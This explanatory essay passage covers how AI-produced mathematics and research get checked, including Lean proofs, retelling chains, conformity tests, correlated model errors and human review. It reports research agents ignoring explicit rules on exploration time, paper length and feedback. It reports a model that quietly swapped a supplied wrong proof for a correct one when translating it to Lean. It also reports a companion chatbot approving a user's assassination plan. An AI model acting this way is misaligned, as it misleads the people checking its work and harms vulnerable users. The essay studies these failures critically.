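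Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The number of failures affects how likely an unchecked proof is to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the model really solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and produced convincing but wrong proofs for 2% of the other 3,700. That would add 74 wrong proofs, so about one in five of the published results would be false despite the low error rate per problem. Checking the proofs in Lean would catch nearly all of these errors.

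Human review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. As of late November, nobody had checked the release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said it had made his work easier but that he did not know whether anyone understood it. Other researchers may build on a result before anyone can explain why it is true.

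Asking another language model is quicker but much less informative. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician consulted ChatGPT, which described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". Neither ChatGPT's verdict nor the manuscript's confident wording settles whether the proof is correct.

### When the code and the paper differ

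Even a proof that Lean accepts may differ from the one people read. OpenAI announced in September that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The company published a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they did not match.

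They first show how this can happen with the simple claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead. Lean accepted the result, confirming the claim without checking the proof they had supplied.

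One step in the Navier–Stokes paper limits the size of a function's derivatives, or rates of change. The paper's version needs information about four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean version needs five, so its result is weaker. Another step uses a different bound and argument in each version.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So the result is probably correct. The risk is to a mathematician who borrows a step from the paper for another problem, believing that Lean has checked it.

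Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text, because this is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. That rules out a perfect general translator, but people can still compare one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did with help from GPT-6 Astra. When they asked it to look for discrepancies in one part of the proof, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes.

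Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the statement proved is the one people care about. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless other properties are proved as well. The author is plainly hostile to OpenAI, but the objection rests on what the code claims to prove, not on a fault in the code.

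A formal theorem statement is easier to check when it is short and familiar. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day. A sceptic needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, and can rely on Lean's kernel to check the rest.

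### Research that its judges rejected

Most research has no equivalent of the kernel. An experiment can run without errors and still fail to answer the question. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents cope with this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work.

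The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers turned out much the same. The team's own account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, adds that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how long the paper could be, and how often to get feedback from AI review tools.

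Two papers are a small sample. Authors who have spent months on a question may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own, but they are also unusually able to notice when an answer misses the point. The models predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may do better.

We would expect this pattern if training works best where results are quick and easy to check. A developer can check whether a program runs and reward a model for it millions of times, but an expert may need days to judge whether an experiment is worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this explanation, and agents may struggle with research for other reasons, such as losing track of a long task. Still, anyone trying to train better research agents would face a practical difficulty, because there are too few experts to grade millions of papers. If a developer used a similar model as the grader, the agents would learn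 to write papers that such a model approves of, including any whose weaknesses it cannot recognise.

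## AI and human networks compared on the same tests, 2023–2026

Human experts have blind spots too, so an AI grader's weaknesses are a reason to prefer people only if people do the same job better. Psychologists have long measured how stories change in retelling and how often people conform to a group. Since 2023, researchers have given language models versions of both tests. Few of these studies also test people, so most comparisons use new results for models and older results for people.

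### Retelling a story

Psychologists still use Bartlett's method, in which each person retells the previous person's version of a story. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that people more readily pass on information that is negative, social or consistent with a stereotype. Language models that summarise the same material show many of these biases. Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran retelling chains with a model in 2023 and found biases that included gender stereotypes and a preference for social and threatening information, according to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024).

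This is probably because models learned from text in which people had already made these choices. When people have distorted a story in the usual ways, a model tends to distort it further in the same direction, so it is a poor check on the story.

Perez and colleagues followed chains of models for much longer. They took 20 texts written by people and had each of six models rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, 50 times in succession. At each step they measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or abusive it was). To find out where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value of a property from its starting value:

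final = *a* + *s* × start.

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeating the process leads to *a* / (1 − *s*), which they call an attractor. The pull towards it is stronger when *s* is smaller. For example, if *a* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.4, a text of 2,000 characters shrinks to 1,400 after 50 retellings, to 1,160 after another 50, and eventually to 1,000. A text of 200 characters grows towards the same length.

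Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing, and looser tasks pulled texts toward their attractors more strongly than rephrasing did. The end point also depended on the model, with chains of GPT-3.5 making texts shorter on average and chains of GPT-4o-mini making them longer. These results resemble Griffiths and Kalish's finding that a chain of learners ends up at their shared prior, although Perez and colleagues measured style, not truth. But *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some chains of rephrasing kept drifting, while others fell into short cycles.

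Human chains are usually much shorter than AI chains. One experiment in *From Storytelling to Facebook* had 1,080 people in 360 chains of three, a length the paper describes as standard. Three retellings can show what people prefer to pass on, but not what stable form a story would eventually reach.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tracked facts instead of style. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 retellings each. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, while hedges had a half-life of one step. The project's cost often survived to the end of a chain, but a councillor's expectation that the budget would rise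 rarely did.

Some of this loss occurred because the models followed the instruction to keep the important parts, which shrank the text to about 50 words. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises the opposite concern about experiments that tell agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible", which may make models look better at preserving content than they normally are. A fair comparison would give people and models the same instruction and chains of the same length.

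Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but a tone that ranged from very hesitant to absolutely certain. After 100 retellings by the models, all ten versions made their claims with nearly the same, moderate confidence. People tend to drop expressions of doubt when they repeat a claim. The models did this too, but they also toned down the exaggerated versions. That makes the exaggerated versions less misleading, but a guess and a well-supported finding would end up sounding alike.

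Emotional intensity also faded. The most excited of five social media posts fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. Strong emotion helps a story spread among people, so a rumour that depends on outrage might do worse in a chain of models than in a human one, while a dull but plausible error might do better. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test this directly.

Their chains mostly deleted information, but translation can also introduce false details. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated texts into other languages and back. In the tenth version of one story, a bus received a $50,000 fine after a large rock came loose from it and forced passing cars off the road. Adding more languages or models to a chain often increased the distortion. Different models can cancel out each other's mistakes when they vote, but in a chain each model adds its own to those it receives.

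### Giving way to a crowd

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three other lines was the same length. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. Participants gave the same wrong answer about 32% of the time. When one of the others gave the right answer, the rate fell to 5.5%.

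*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave a similar test to 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model first answered a question alone. If it answered correctly, it saw the question again with wrong answers from seven scripted participants. In some conditions, the prompt also assigned the model and the other participants to groups, such as "Blue" and "Green" or AI and human.

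The table shows the results next to the human figures that Soffer and colleagues quote, which come from Asch and a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues.

| Who gives the wrong answer | People who go along | Models that answer at once | Models that reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else, with no groups | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Everyone else, all from the same group as the subject | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
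| Everyone else, all from another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| All but one (no groups for people; the subject's own group for models) | 5.5% | 16.4% | 7.1% |

With no groups involved, models gave way to a unanimous majority less than half as often as people. When the majority came from another group, models that answered at once gave way about as often as people did, and with one correct ally they gave way about three times as often as people with an ally. The comparison is rough because Asch's participants could see the lines and had to disagree with people in the same room. The smallest model gave way 40.8% of the time, and no other model did so more than 16.9% of the time. Models gave way most on the tasks they found hardest.

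The rates also measure different things. Soffer and colleagues set each model to give its most probable answer every time, so 13.3% is a share of questions, not of agents. A hundred copies of one model with the same prompt would all give way on the same questions, while some people in a group that size would usually hold out.

One dissenter is often enough to free other people from following a majority, but in this test a correct answer from a member of the majority's group made almost no difference to the models. If the majority belonged to the model's own group and the lone dissenter did not, the model was even more likely to follow the majority, at 21.4%. This is a serious weakness in a network that relies on somebody speaking up. But the evidence is mixed. Soffer and colleagues cite one study in which a few correct answers reduced conformity on visual tasks and another in which a single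 correct ally increased conformity in most models. When the models in their own test reasoned before answering, an ally from the model's own group also helped it resist a wrong majority from another group.

Models also respond to labels that nobody has verified. Conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6% when the prompt described the mistaken participants as safety-aligned or safety-audited systems, and fell to 6.2% when it said they lacked these credentials. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) similarly found that describing a group as experts mattered more than its size, though larger groups did have more influence, as they do on people.

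None of the models Soffer and colleagues tested is close to the current frontier, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill in the blank in sentences such as one describing a plain-looking soup as "surprisingly ___". They then told the model that other participants had all picked the word it had used less often, and asked it to choose between the words.

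When the other participants favoured a word the model sometimes used itself, that word's share of the answers rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 with ten. With ten, the share rose by 30 points for words the model had never used but that were close in meaning to its favourite, and did not rise for words with a very different meaning. Increasing the number of other participants from five to ten made little difference.

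Several words fit each sentence, and a model can reasonably switch between them, so these shifts don't measure error. But they suggest that the false claims most likely to spread are wrong answers to close questions. A group might easily lead a current model to one of these, but probably couldn't get it to accept a claim it would otherwise rate as absurd. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could lead a model to an answer far from its original one through a series of small, plausible steps, though they did not test this.

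Resisting a consensus is useful only when the consensus is wrong. Qu and colleagues (2026), cited by Soffer and colleagues, found that reasoning made models less likely to accept a consensus whether it was wrong or right.

How much weight a crowd deserves depends on how its members reached their answers. If you are right 95% of the time on a question with two options, the odds in favour of your answer are 19 to 1. Now suppose seven other people disagree with you, each of whom is right only 60% of the time. If they decided separately, their combined odds are 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, and you should be only 53% confident. If six of them copied the seventh, the odds against you are 1.5 to 1, and you should still be 93% confident.

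### How many opinions a thousand models are worth

Statisticians describe this difference with an effective number of sources. Let *n* sources estimate the same quantity, such as a price, with errors that have the same variance *σ*². If *ρ* is the average correlation between two sources' errors, the average of all *n* estimates has an error variance of

*σ*² (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

With *m* independent sources, the error variance would be *σ*²/*m*. The two are equal when

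*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

so *m* is the number of independent sources that would do equally well.

| Average correlation of errors | 10 sources are worth | 100 sources | 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, so adding more sources soon stops helping. Finding sources with different weaknesses can help a great deal.

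In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, then compared the ratings with scores the researchers had given 450 of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. By the formula, 20 models with errors correlated at that level are worth about one and a half independent ones.

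This probably overstates the problem. Kim and colleagues calculated every model's error by subtracting the same human score, so any mistake in that score appears as an error shared by all the models. If the human scores were as unreliable as the models' and wrong in unrelated ways, the true correlation between the models' errors would be about 0.3. Even then, a thousand models would provide only about as much information as three independent ones.

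Kim and colleagues also used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. These rates cannot go into the formula because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong. But the rates do show that models, even those from different companies, tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong.

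More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and size. As models improve, the questions they still fail may increasingly be those with a very tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key, so the pattern does not necessarily mean that progress makes models more gullible. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had failed. On one question, every model gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, all but one did. Some of this agreement arose from flaws in the test, and in those cases the models' shared answer was a useful sign that the question needed checking.

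A majority vote among AI models corrects few errors when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had made independent errors and each been right 70% of the time, the vote would have been right on 95%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that agents still accepted more than half of a set of unsupported rumours after a majority vote or a second review of the same evidence.

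An AI judge can go wrong for the same reason. When Kim and colleagues used some of the models to mark the others' answers, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews a quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models to rank the same CVs and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected because they were badly suited to the job. But applying to other firms would help an applicant whom one model had wrongly rejected much less than the number of firms suggests.

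These studies did not give the same questions to a large group of people, so it is harder to say how people compare. People are also drawn to tempting wrong answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), quoted by Kim and colleagues, found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. This suggests that people would be more independent on other tasks too, but it is not evidence about errors, since two similar stories can both be good. Human sources can also be less independent than they look. For example, four influential papers on β amyloid all came from one laboratory.

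### When people are supposed to be the check

A human reviewer adds most when she knows something the AI systems do not, but often she sees only the end of a chain of retellings. Ghafouri and Ferrara had people read either original texts or versions that had been through 100 retellings. Readers rated the retold versions as more credible and more polished, but they remembered fewer facts and saw less balance between viewpoints. The memory result is partly trivial, because readers cannot remember facts that are no longer in the text. The credibility ratings are more worrying, because the retellings had removed many of the hedges, quotations and named sources that a reviewer could have used to check the story.

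Review works better when the reviewer can check claims against an outside source. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives two examples from American courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief containing invented citations and quotations, which the federal judge discovered. In April 2025, lawyers for Anthropic used Claude to format their citations, and people in court noticed the errors it had introduced. Citations are well suited to checking because the case named either exists or does not, and lawyers have a reason to check their opponents' work. In both cases, an ordinary outside check was enough to catch errors in fluent text, though two examples cannot show how many such errors go unnoticed.

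Osler, of the University of Exeter, is more concerned with conversations in which the person supplies the false belief. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks telling Sarai, his Replika chatbot, about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*. The chatbot's replies were approving, described him as well trained and treated the plan as workable. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

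Osler calls this a distributed delusion, a false belief that the person and the chatbot sustain together. She builds on a thought experiment about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook. Some philosophers count the notebook as part of his memory because he relies on it as other people rely on their brains. A chatbot can store someone's beliefs like a notebook, but it also replies like a companion. The University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* quotes her as saying this can make false beliefs "feel shared with another, and thereby more real".

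The point about evidence does not depend on whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind. Nearly all of Sarai's information about Chail came from Chail, and its approval gave him no reason to believe he was an assassin if it would have approved anyway. Someone who counts each such approval as an independent opinion makes the same mistake as an agent that counts copies of one message as separate sources. His confidence can grow just as quickly, creating a self-reinforcing fiction in a network of only two members.

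The case does not establish that the chatbot caused Chail's delusion or that he would have stayed at home without it. Doctors had diagnosed him with a delusional illness, and he was using an early chatbot app. People encourage each other's delusions too. Osler argues that a chatbot is always available, adapts to its user and tends to agree, while a friend may eventually become alarmed. She thinks developers can help by building in fact-checking and making chatbots less flattering. She is more concerned that a chatbot depends on what users tell it about their lives. A friend might have visited Chail and seen that something was wrong.

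In such a conversation, the chatbot can accept the user's account of his life as accurate, while the user treats the chatbot's reply as a second opinion on it. Adding a person to an AI network therefore does not stop it from reinforcing its own fictions unless that person brings in outside evidence.

### The two kinds of network side by side

Neither Soffer and colleagues' models nor Asch's participants were penalised for wrong answers, and the participants risked only embarrassment if they disagreed. These tests therefore show little about how either kind of network behaves when errors have serious consequences. They do show that changes are easier to trace in machine networks. Ghafouri and Ferrara kept all 100 versions, so they could find the step at which a detail disappeared, whereas a rumour passed from person to person usually leaves no such record.

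In the table, "measured" marks results from an experiment or a count, some of them from a single case. "Argued" marks conclusions that rest on reasoning or examples.

| | Human networks | AI networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of evidence | People can look for themselves, but learn most things from others (argued) | Agents get text, messages and tool results, and can look only where somebody has connected them (argued) |
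| Independence: following a wrong majority | 32% of trials, or 5.5% with one correct ally (measured) | 13.3% of trials, with almost no help from an ally in the majority's group (measured) |
| Independence: making the same mistake | Probably less alike than models, judging by creative tasks (argued) | Two models that are both wrong give the same answer 42% to 60% of the time (measured) |
| Cost of being wrong | Sometimes falls on the believer, as with a contaminated well, and sometimes on others, as in the witch trials (argued) | Falls on owners, customers or the public, unless training penalises the error (argued) |
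| Speed | Twelve years of contrary data barely changed the literature on β amyloid (measured, one case) | Four agents spent four days looking for an invented mailing list (measured, one case); agents could rewrite their records in minutes once they accepted a correction (argued) |
| Tracing an error | Greenberg could follow 675 citations through published papers (measured, one case); most conversations leave no record (argued) | Logs can show where a detail disappeared (measured); an error learned in training is harder to trace (argued) |
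| Reversing an error | Published corrections may not reach the people who hold the belief (argued) | Deleting selected messages cut false answers from 58% to 2% (measured); an error in a model's weights requires retraining or an outside check at every use (argued) |
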